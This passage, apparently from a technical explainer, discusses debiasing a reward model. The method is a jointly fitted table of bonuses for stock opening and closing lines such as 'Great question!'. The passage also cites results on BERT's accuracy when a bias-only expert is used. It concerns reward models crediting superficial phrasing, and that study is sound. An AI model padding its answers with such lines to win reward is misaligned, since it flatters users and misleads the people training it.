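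If both responses in a pair contain a listed line, the expert would use the difference between the two lines' bonuses. Adding separate tables for other parts of the response could count the same evidence twice. For example, if one assistant always opens with "Great question!" and closes with "Hope this helps!", the same wins would raise the bonuses in both tables. The developer would need to fit the tables jointly.

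The table would also remove credit from closing lines that deserve it, such as a suggestion to see a doctor. He, Zha and Wang found that the damage from an expert given too much information depends on the main model. When the expert was given all the words but not their order, accuracy on ordinary test examples fell from 90.8% to 84.7% for BERT, a pretrained language model, and from 85.3% to 62.6% for a simpler network. Leaving useful closing lines out of the table would limit this loss, but someone would have to decide which are useful. None of the studies described here tested such a table on a reward model.
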